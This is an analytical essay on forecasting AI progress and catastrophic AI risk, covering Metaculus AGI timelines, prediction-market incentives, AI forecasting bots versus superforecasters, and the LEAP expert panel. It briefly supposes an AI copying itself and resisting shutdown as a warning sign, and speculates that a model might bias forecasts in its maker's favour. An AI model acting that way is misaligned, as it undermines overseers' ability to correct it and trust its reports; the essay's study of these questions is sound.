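In 2020 the crowd estimated that AGI was roughly fifty years away, but by early 2025 its estimate had moved to the early 2030s. Forecasts should change with news, and there was plenty of it, including the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. But forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own changes. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2035 and expects, on average, to say 40% next year, she should say 40% now. One large shift might have been a fair response to a surprise, but repeated moves towards earlier dates suggest that the crowd was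 slow to learn, as it was on benchmarks.

Critics mostly object to the definition. A system could do most of an AI company's research, which matters greatly for risk, and still fail the model car test. Another could pass all four tests but be unable to work alone for a week. Metaculus has a second question, for "weakly general" AI, whose conversation test refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs. For both questions, the median date also leaves out how widely the forecast is spread. A crowd that puts half its probability before 2032 may put a little or a lot before 2028 or after 2050, and headlines rarely include those figures.

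Forecasters who predicted either date in 2020 could not receive a final score while the question stayed open. The crowd's date may prove accurate, but for now its credibility rests on Metaculus' record on other questions.

### A million questions

The largest study of crowd forecasts appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and his colleagues collected 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subject areas. They found that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. The economist Tabarrok (2026) praised this result in a blog post, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

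Gilead's team also found errors that matter for AI risk. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), an article in Russian, the platforms gave too high a probability to events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, all subjects on which a government worried about AI would want forecasts. They gave too low a probability to events connected with elections.

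The bias on technology probably doesn't contradict the finding that forecasts about AI were mostly too low, though the two seem to conflict, because they probably concern different things. Many market questions on technology are about whether a company will launch a product by a certain date. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket, groups technology launches with celebrity events and internet memes in an "Other" category that holds 42.5% of Polymarket's markets. A crowd could easily expect products to launch sooner than they do and still underestimate how soon AI will reach a given test score. Correcting an AI forecast by the average bias for "technology" might therefore make it worse.

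The platforms were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Accuracy kept improving as the event approached, mainly because traders got better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. The early calibration is limited evidence about AI questions, because few contracts run as long as ten years. A quarter of a ten-year contract is two and a half years, while a quarter of a four-week contract is one week.

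An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, ended by claiming that the future may be knowable earlier and more broadly than people assume. The published version adds that the platforms do not provide certainty about individual events, which limits their use for forecasting a catastrophe, since that is a single event.

### A ten-year contract at the wrong price

On a question that resolves in ten years, a market price can be badly wrong without anyone having a reason to correct it. Suppose an AI accident has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, but the market prices it at 20%. A trader who knows this can buy "no" for 80 cents. It has a 90% chance of paying $1, so she expects 90 cents. Her expected gain is 12.5% over ten years, or about 1.2% a year, but she could earn 4% a year from a savings account without risk.

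If an accident has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, a "no" contract will pay 90 cents on average. A trader who can earn 4% a year on savings should value that at about 61 cents today, and would buy "no" only below that price, when the market shows more than a 39% chance of an accident. A "yes" contract will pay 10 cents on average, which is worth just under 7 cents today. The market can therefore show anything from 7% to 39% without offering a patient trader a profit.

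Interest on the money tied up in the contract removes most of the problem. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024. The table compares what the trader could expect from an 80-cent "no" contract.

| Arrangement | Expected return per year |
|---|---|
| Hold for ten years without interest | 1.2% |
| Keep the 80 cents in savings instead | 4.0% |
| Hold for ten years with 4% interest on the stake | 4.8% |
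| Sell after one year, if the price has moved to 90 cents | 12.5% |

Even with interest, she gains less than one percentage point a year over a savings account. A 1% chance each year that the exchange fails and loses her money would more than cancel that gain, and many exchanges have closed within ten years. The last row shows how a distant contract, such as the one on the 2028 presidential election, can still trade actively. But she earns that return only if other traders correct the price soon, and they face the same calculation. On a quiet AI question, each trader may reasonably wait for someone else to correct the price.

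### Bets that nobody could collect

Markets on human extinction fail for another reason. A "yes" contract pays only when nobody is left to spend the money, so it is worth nothing to any buyer, however likely extinction is. A "no" contract pays $1 in every future where its owner is alive, so even someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction should pay nearly full price for it, as long as the exchange pays interest. The price of "yes" would fall towards zero, and people might find that reassuring. Without interest, "no" on a ten-year contract is worth at most 68 cents and "yes" is worth nothing, so no one has a reason to put up the $1 that the pair costs.

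Points have the same flaw. Suppose you think the chance of extinction is q and report p. Under the Brier score, the usual expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rewards honesty. But you will never see the penalty for the case in which everyone dies, which leaves

(1 − q)p²

and this is smallest at p = 0. A forecaster who cares only about points should say 0%, whatever she believes. Prizes, medals and job offers all work this way.

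Lesser catastrophes cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a score or a payment would matter only a fraction w as much to you after a disaster as it does now. Your best report is then

p = wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q)

If your true estimate is 20% and you would care half as much afterwards, you should report about 11%.

One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't done so by 2030. If he could instead borrow at 2% a year above inflation, the deal would be worth taking only if he thought the chance of extinction by then was above about 35%. Such a bet can work between two people who trust each other for thirteen years, but it would be hard to run for thousands of strangers. A pessimist who has spent the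 money may not pay it back, and an exchange that required a deposit from him would take away the money he had been advanced.

Even honest forecasts of rare events are hard to check. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?* sorted Metaculus forecasts into bands five percentage points wide and found that the crowd overestimated events with probabilities near zero. The lowest band includes both the 0.38% and the 3% from the XPT, so the result doesn't show which is more accurate. Telling them apart would take about 100 similar, independent questions. If each event had a 3% chance, the probability that none of the 100 happened would be only 5%, compared with 68% if each had a 0.38% chance. Nobody can write 100 independent questions about AI ending the world, and in 2023 Metaculus had only eight questions on which it could score a yes/no forecast made five years ahead.

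### Questions that resolve sooner

A common remedy is to ask about nearer events that would change people's minds about the catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this after the XPT with 22 people who disagreed about AI, and reported the findings in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the questions resolving by 2030 that would change their estimates most. Neither group moved much towards the other, and one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

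Suppose the event is a warning sign, such as an AI system copying itself and resisting shutdown in a test.

| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the warning sign by 2030 | 50% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it appears | 25% | 1% |
| Risk if it does not | 15% | 0.02% |
| Overall risk today | 20% | 0.12% |

If the sign appears, the groups end up 24 points apart, further than they started, and if it doesn't, they are still 15 points apart. A forecaster's current estimate is already the average of what she expects to believe later, so only an event to which the two groups assign very different probabilities can bring them closer, and usually only slightly. Short-term questions are good for identifying who understands AI progress, but the XPT provides no evidence that the same people are right about catastrophe.

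Conditional questions can help forecast a distant event by breaking it into steps. Suppose the chance of the warning sign by 2030 is 20%, the chance that it leads to a serious accident by 2035 is 25%, and the chance that such an accident becomes a catastrophe is 10%. Multiplying them gives 0.5%. A platform could score the first forecast in 2030, but it would have to annul the second question in 80% of cases and the third in 95%, because the earlier steps wouldn't have happened. People also disagree most about the final step. If its chance is 1% rather than 10%, the total falls to 0.05%, and if it is 50%, the total rises to 2.5%. The platform would therefore collect the fewest scores on the step that matters most to the estimate.

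### Paying experts to predict one another

The most ambitious fix scores forecasts without using the outcome at all. In reciprocal scoring, two groups answer the same question separately, and the organisers reward each group for how closely it predicts the other's median. The organisers can pay within days, even on a question about 2100. If both groups have the same evidence and neither knows anything special about the other, each group's best guess at the other's answer is the answer the evidence supports.

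Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed the method in 2021 and tested it on questions with known outcomes. Teams rewarded this way were about as accurate as teams rewarded for accuracy, and both did better than people with neither incentive. The XPT then used the method for questions that would not resolve for decades. The test is encouraging, but it covered only questions on which both teams could look up useful evidence and might have been right anyway.

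The method rewards agreement, and people can agree on a wrong number. Suppose you believe the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% but expect the other group to say 2%. You then expect a squared error of 0.0064 if you report 10% and zero if you report 2%. If the other group also believes 10% but expects your group to say 2%, both groups report 2% and get perfect scores.

The groups' opinions of each other matter most when the groups differ as much as those in the XPT. A superforecaster who knows that AI experts worry more can score well by reporting the experts' figure without being persuaded by it. Organisers could avoid this by drawing both groups at random from one pool and keeping them apart, but the groups would then share the pool's biases. Two teams of superforecasters asked about AI benchmarks in 2022 would have earned top scores for agreeing on forecasts that were too low.

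## Whether AI forecasters replace the crowd

Forecasting sites struggle to find people to answer questions that resolve slowly, including most questions about AI risk. An AI forecaster will answer as many questions as someone pays for. If it is also as accurate as the best human forecasters, a site may not need a crowd.

AI forecasters range from simple to elaborate. Metaculus runs some of the simple ones, which receive the question, its resolution criteria and a summary of recent news. Their prompts instruct the model to note how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be No or Yes, before giving a probability. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament that Metaculus ran, is more elaborate. According to its maker, it searches several sources at once, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question and combines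 several forecasts into one.

### How they compare with people

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests AI systems only on events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in their training data. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) still runs the test, with 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from data series, such as share prices or counts of riots, and half from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND's platform. The human standard is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. That median clearly beat every AI system tested at the time.

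By autumn 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended the trend in *How well can large language models predict the future?* and expected parity in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the top system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a shortfall like the one FRI saw would appear by chance about 41% of the time. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from markets and platforms.

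Metaculus runs a separate comparison, FutureEval, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions. Ten pro forecasters answered 99 of these, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using the other questions, to avoid choosing bots that were merely lucky on the 99. It then combined the forecasts within each team and compared the two teams' results.

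On a yes/no question the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b ÷ h)

where b is the probability the bot team gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the human team gave. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
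|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero |

The bots would score −20.03 if they gave 50% to an outcome that the pros gave 61%. They would score −1.25 if the pros gave it 50.6%, and −0.26 if the pros gave it about 50.1%.

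Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup alongside people. A system from the startup Mantic finished fourth in the Cup that ended in January 2026. In the spring Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen, another startup, came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares these placings to exhibition results, even though he works with Preseen and had an interest in presenting them as more significant.

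A Cup is a weak test because most entrants answer only some of the questions, while a bot can answer all of them. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among the 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 people who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

### Why the descriptions differ

Alexander wrote in November 2026 that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. Metaculus published its spring results in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, responded to FRI with *Not So Fast*.

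Part of the disagreement comes from different readings of a statistical near-tie. In spring the pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were by larger margins. The interval for the average difference runs from a modest lead for the pros to a small lead for the bots, so it doesn't show that the pros are better or that the two are equal. Comparing individuals instead of teams gives a different result. In spring, nine of the ten pros beat every individual bot. In summer, pros took the top four places but only six of the top ten.

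The human forecasts in ForecastBench are also more than two years old. Good Judgment objects that its superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. FRI accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, because it has to compare new AI systems with the 2024 forecasts indirectly, through older models. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

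Good Judgment also cited Metaculus, saying its pros had led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was fair for most of the contests up to mid-2025, but Metaculus had not yet published the spring 2026 results. Readers relying on either company's summary in July would have missed how quickly the gap was closing.

### Five minutes and eight dollars

The case against human crowds depends more on cost than on accuracy. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a system from FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance after five minutes, using 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

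At $8 per AI forecast, forecasting once on each of the 409 questions that RAND's platform ever published would cost about $3,300. INFER's yearly grant was more than a thousand times as much, though it had to cover far more than forecasting. An AI forecaster can also read sources that few volunteers would. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville estimates that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

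Sponsors could replace the crowd with AI even if AI forecasts no better than people do. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because nobody can remove most of the remaining error. Even if they are right, AI would still match the crowd at a small fraction of the price.

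### Reading the crowd's price

One objection to replacing the crowd with AI is that some AI forecasts are based on human ones. ForecastBench gives each system the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before its own forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied this figure. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the figures it was shown, and 26 of 122 were identical.

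In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 423,396 forecasts on questions that had since resolved. Of 527 entries with enough answers to test, 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted the price they saw. After correcting for the number of tests, none did reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

FRI scores forecasts on an index where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. It also ran its own basic models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without it.

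| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| FRI's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's basic models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the basic models had almost no useful information. But they also had no access to news, so the result doesn't show that a specialised system needs a human crowd. The superforecasters saw prices too, so access to prices doesn't explain how AI caught up. Forecasts close to the market price are also weak evidence of copying, because half of these questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecast would be close to the price.

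A Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions gives clearer evidence about whether AI forecasters rely on the crowd. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper's AI system did only as well as the market, and according to the system's written reasoning for one decision, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment also says its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they held their forecast of a cut at 100% while traders were in the low 90s, though one correct forecast doesn't show that such confidence is usually justified.

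AI systems that read prices can be useful while people are still setting them. If people left, the systems would increasingly read one another's forecasts. On a platform that uses a median, if 60 of 100 forecasters always repeat the current median, it can't move, whatever the other 40 have found out.

The benchmark also leaves out neglected questions, where a substitute for the crowd would be most useful. Karger and colleagues chose market questions with a lot of human trading because these tend to be better written. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how AI does on a question with three forecasters and a price that nobody has updated for months.

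### Many bots, few models

A crowd of bots doesn't seem to improve with size the way a human crowd can. In summer 2026 the ten best bots together scored −0.26 against the pros, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Many of the extra bots were worse, so this doesn't prove that their mistakes overlap. The spring results for the best bots are more suggestive of overlap. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten all scored around −2, as the averaging formula predicts when errors are similar, but those differences are small enough to be noise.

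The bots also often rely on the same model. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten best-placed makers who answered a survey after the spring tournament used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some makers try to compensate. The developer of nostreambot, the highest-placed bot with public code, added xAI's Grok partly because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models. The agreement between FutureSearch and Preseen about colds is less reassuring than agreement between two people who had never met, because the two systems may use similar models and have probably read many of the same pages.

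### Distant questions and questions about AI

ForecastBench's questions about data series have eight horizons, from a week to ten years. The first forecasts were made in July 2024, and the three-year ones will not come due until July 2027, so FRI has only been able to score these questions at horizons of up to one year. The questions in FutureEval's spring tournament all resolved by the end of May. Neither test can yet show whether AI is good at forecasting the 2030s.

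AI forecasters are also largely untested on conditional questions. Alexander reports that FRI tried such questions about a year earlier and found AI significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Its researchers expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new benchmark.

AI could help separate a policy's effect from the circumstances that led a government to adopt it. An AI forecaster can estimate the outcome for every combination of the relevant circumstances, and then compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes/no factors make 1,024 combinations. No human panel would work through them all, but AI forecasts at $8 each would cost about $8,200. At least one company does something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works. FRI is testing the idea on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

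The systems have underestimated AI progress, as people have, and they gave the same 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem. They may also be wrong about policy. Alexander asked two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it 1% and Preseen 2.2%. He supports such a treaty, and he dismissed the forecasts because AI had no proven record on questions of that kind, though he admitted that this looked bad. Policymakers with a stake in the answer could dismiss an AI forecast just as easily.

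An AI forecaster also has a conflict of interest when the question is about AI. If nearly all the best bots run on one company's model, that model would be forecasting its own maker's accidents and delays. Training could have made its forecasts too optimistic about its maker or too pessimistic about AI in general, and every bot built on it would share the error. There is no direct evidence of such a bias, and neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval is designed to find it. A simple check would be to ask models from rival companies to forecast accidents at each company and see whether each model gives its own maker lower odds. Human crowds can be biased too, since many of Manifold's regulars work at AI companies, but a site can recruit people who don't.

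### What bots do to a forecasting site

Prize money has already moved towards bots. Metaculus's spring bot tournament had a $50,000 prize pool, ten times the current Cup's, and Metaculus's *FutureEval* puts the total for bot makers at $175,000 a year. If bots shared the Cup's prizes on the same terms as people, they would take much of that money too. Three of the top five on 20 August were bots, and they would get 59% of the money going to those five, because prizes are proportional to the square of each score.

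On real-money markets, bots compete with people. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat it, because his system had taken most of the easy profits and other people's AI systems were now competing for the rest. This is one person's account, but it suggests that skilled human traders will have less to win.

There is no sign so far that bots are driving people away from Metaculus. The Cup had about 550 entrants in summer 2025, about 540 that autumn and 1,130 in spring 2026. The number who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions went from 51 to 42 to 54, so the extra entrants added hardly anyone to this group. These counts stop before a bot led the Cup. There are no public figures on human participation since then, or on whether bots have improved forecasts on questions with few forecasters.

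People may well keep forecasting even if AI does it better, since many still play chess decades after computers overtook them. But nobody pays those chess players to find the best move. A forecasting site could likewise keep the volunteers who forecast for fun and still lose a sponsor who only wanted the forecasts.

Sites keep bots and people apart mainly by labelling accounts. Metaculus also leaves bots out of the crowd's forecast and gives them their own tournaments. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents expert, Metaculus and AI forecasts side by side, with the reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, so readers can see where the forecasts differ.

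Labels don't identify people who ask an AI before they forecast, and de Neufville reports that top human forecasters already use AI for research and analysis. If a hundred people consulted the same model and the correlation between their errors rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the crowd's expected squared error would rise from 0.505σ² to 0.703σ², where σ² is each person's expected squared error. The model would have to cut each person's squared error by about 28% to offset the increase.

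## Which arrangement could track AI risk for a decade

AI forecasters make it cheap to keep answering a question that stays open until 2036. Somebody still has to pay for them, replace each model when its maker retires it, and rule on how the question turned out. Anyone who wants to track AI risk for ten years needs:

- the same questions, in the same words, every year, because a forecast can move merely because the wording did;
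- enough sponsors, or enough money in advance, to survive losing any one of them;
- rulings that people accept even when they lose by them;
- a public archive of questions, forecasts and rulings that would outlast the organisation;
- a named user, such as an agency, an AI company or a grantmaker, who has said what they will do if a forecast changes.

If each sponsor has an 80% chance of renewing its funding each time, a site with one sponsor has a 41% chance of lasting ten years. With three sponsors, any one of which could fund the site alone, the chance rises to 79%. This assumes the three decide independently, which the main funders of forecasting have not always done.

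### An open platform

Metaculus is eleven years old, and its crowd has been estimating the date of AGI since 2020 or earlier. Anyone can read its questions and rulings. Adding a forecaster costs Metaculus almost nothing, while a panel has to recruit and pay each member. The Metaculus code is public, so another group could run the software if the site closed. By early 2025 volunteers were running about 40 communities on the site, where they could post questions on subjects the staff would not cover.

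Metaculus has also begun to combine precise questions into indexes, starting with one on how ready the world is for AGI. According to Metaculus, each question has a weight and a direction, which is whether a higher forecast raises or lowers the index. This could help a long-running tracker, since staff could replace a question without abandoning the series. They would have to ask the old and new questions together for a while to separate the effect of the switch from a real change in opinion.

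However, someone who copies the code doesn't get the forecasters with it. PredictionBook's code is public too, and the site still closed. Metaculus has relied heavily on one philanthropic funder, and it can't require its volunteers to update a dull question about AI accidents every quarter. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published Metaculus's probabilities on respiratory disease, which is a precedent for a named user, but no agency is known to have done the same with Metaculus's forecasts about AI.

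### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question the same people about AI every month. Earlier surveys mostly asked different people each time. Between two of them, the median date AI researchers gave for AGI moved from 2061 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers had learned from AI's progress or simply kept placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. Questioning the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell which of these happened.

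Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. FRI drew up a list of about 4,000 leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, and let people it had invited recommend others. About 7% of those on the list took part, but only 3.5% of the company staff did. Counting the recommended people, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, including 12 from *Time*'s lists of the most influential people in AI. FRI also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

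People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who answered but 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of those who answered and 18% of those invited. FRI weights the groups to correct for this when it calculates results, and the correction made no meaningful difference. But company employees who agree to forecast AI risk every month may not think like colleagues who refuse, and weighting by group can't correct for that.

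Each survey has five or six questions and comes with background data. For a full year of 12 surveys, FRI pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000. It also gives prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. Human and AI judges award further prizes for the best written reasons, and FRI keeps the judging criteria secret so that participants can't tailor their reasons to them.

Dropout from LEAP has been modest so far. The number of experts who finished a survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, but by only 4% between the second and third. *Wave 2* (2025) shows 58 superforecasters still answering in September 2025. In spring 2026, nine months after the first round, 264 of the experts and superforecasters who had answered it also answered the eighth. That is at least two-thirds of the original group, or a retention rate of about 95% a month.

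If people kept leaving at that rate, about a fifth of the original panel would remain after three years, and one or two people after ten. The most loyal members would leave more slowly, but FRI would still have to replace most of the panel. The median could then move because newcomers think differently. FRI can check for this by comparing only people who answered in both rounds being compared, as it did in the eighth round.

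That round was the first to repeat a question from the opening survey, which asked participants to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", and electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century". Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among returning experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level.

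LEAP's experts, like most forecasters, have underestimated AI's progress. In 2025 their median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath in 2030, and they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Both had happened by September 2026. In spring 2026 their median forecast was that by the end of the year AI could complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

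In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides the first two columns of figures, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) provides the last.

| By the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | With no assumption |
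|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The experts gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The next round asked about benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts expected about 1.1 million fewer deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria by 2050 under rapid AI progress than under slow progress.

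The definition of a catastrophe can change such figures more than the choice of experts does. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts with the Delphi method, in which participants revise their answers after anonymous feedback from the group. The experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. LEAP's 0.3% covers nearly the same period, but only for outcomes with hundreds of millions of deaths. An official comparing the two numbers would need to see both definitions beside them.

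LEAP has three weaknesses as a tracker of AI risk. Most of its questions so far have been new, so few forecasts can be followed over time. Open Philanthropy was its main institutional funder, alongside the donor Craig Falls, but has since closed its Forecasting Fund. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes LEAP as a three-year project, so it would end in 2028, before any of its questions about 2030 resolve.

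Some questions can also be resolved only if the panel still exists. LEAP's AGI question, which runs to 2100, counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that it has. An earlier question asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which FRI first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. FRI corrected this after critics pointed out that a predicted share of the panel is not a probability. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of it winning the most votes could be zero.

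Clear criteria can still exclude relevant events. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

### Contracts on AI companies and computing power

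Real-money markets have paying customers, so they don't depend on a philanthropist's continued funding. They also react faster than a monthly panel would. When the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", traders in a contract on the company's value cut their estimate from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then returned to $550 billion within a day or two, according to Astral Codex Ten. That week's prices suggested that traders didn't expect the order to cripple the company.

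The most ambitious AI exchange is MNX, built by former Manifold executives including Stephen Grugett. According to DigitalToday, its products are futures on the value of AI startups, contracts on AI-related shares and the price of computing power, and an AI prediction market. MNX collects orders for 200 milliseconds and fills them together at one price, so that nobody gains by being a few milliseconds faster.

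In October 2026 the crypto exchange MNX launched futures on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot that expire at the end of 2027. BigGo Finance's *Crypto Exchange MNX Debuts 2027-Expiry Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic Valuations* (2026) reports that traders can borrow to take positions of up to three times their deposit. Long-dated contracts tie up traders' money, and borrowing cuts the amount to as little as a third of the position. But a trader who borrows the maximum loses her whole deposit if the price moves against her by a third, even if she turns out to be right in 2027.

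If a company stays private, MNX settles its contract using the company's valuation in funding rounds or sales of existing shares, and as a last resort it can set the price itself. That is a weak point for a contract meant to inform outsiders. Polymarket uses data from Nasdaq Private Market for its contracts on private companies, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Launches Prediction Markets on Private Company Valuations With Nasdaq Data*. Exchanges can also date the same event differently. *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs* (Armani, 2026) found that, for contracts on when AI companies will list their shares, Kalshi settles when a company confirms the listing and Polymarket when the shares start trading, usually a day or two later.

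The law still restricts these contracts more than sports betting. MNX doesn't accept US customers, and Polymarket offers its valuation markets only on its international platform (DeFi Rate, *Inside the First Polymarket Private Valuation Markets for OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic*). Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that the exchange company CME Group would miss its early October target for futures on the cost of renting AI chips because it lacked regulatory approval.

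Demand is also uncertain. By early November, traders had put about $319,000 into Polymarket's market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, roughly one six-thousandth of what Kalshi took on the World Cup final. Markets on chip rental prices may attract more trading, because data centre owners lose money when rents fall and would pay for protection.

None of these contracts measures risk directly. Anthropic's value could rise because its models are safer or because they are more powerful and harder to control. Contracts on AI benchmarks come closer, but some traders would know the answers in advance. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if any model passes 90% on a test costs 40 cents, and an employee has already seen an unreleased model score 93%. If she buys, the price becomes more accurate, which helps anyone who only reads it. But the people who sold to her lose money, and they may stop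 trading once they suspect insiders. A company can forbid its staff to trade, but it will struggle to catch a friend who trades for them.

Traders could also change the result. Someone could buy 500,000 of those contracts for $200,000 and gain $300,000 if any model passed. That gain would pay for a lot of work tuning an existing model to that kind of question. The benchmark would then be a worse measure of AI in general, which would mislead even forecasters who had never placed a bet. Keeping the test questions secret and limiting how much each person can bet would help, but a betting limit also gives honest traders less reason to do research.

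### A question bank for AI forecasters

FRI has already built a version of this. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), launched in September 2026, asks four leading AI models the same questions about catastrophe and publishes the median of their forecasts. The questions cover several levels of harm and dates from six months ahead to 2100, far more than a human panel would be willing to forecast, and each forecast can use the latest news.

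In September AIRO put the chance of an AI catastrophe on LEAP's scale at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the LEAP experts' estimate. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Nobody can yet say whether the models or the experts are more accurate.

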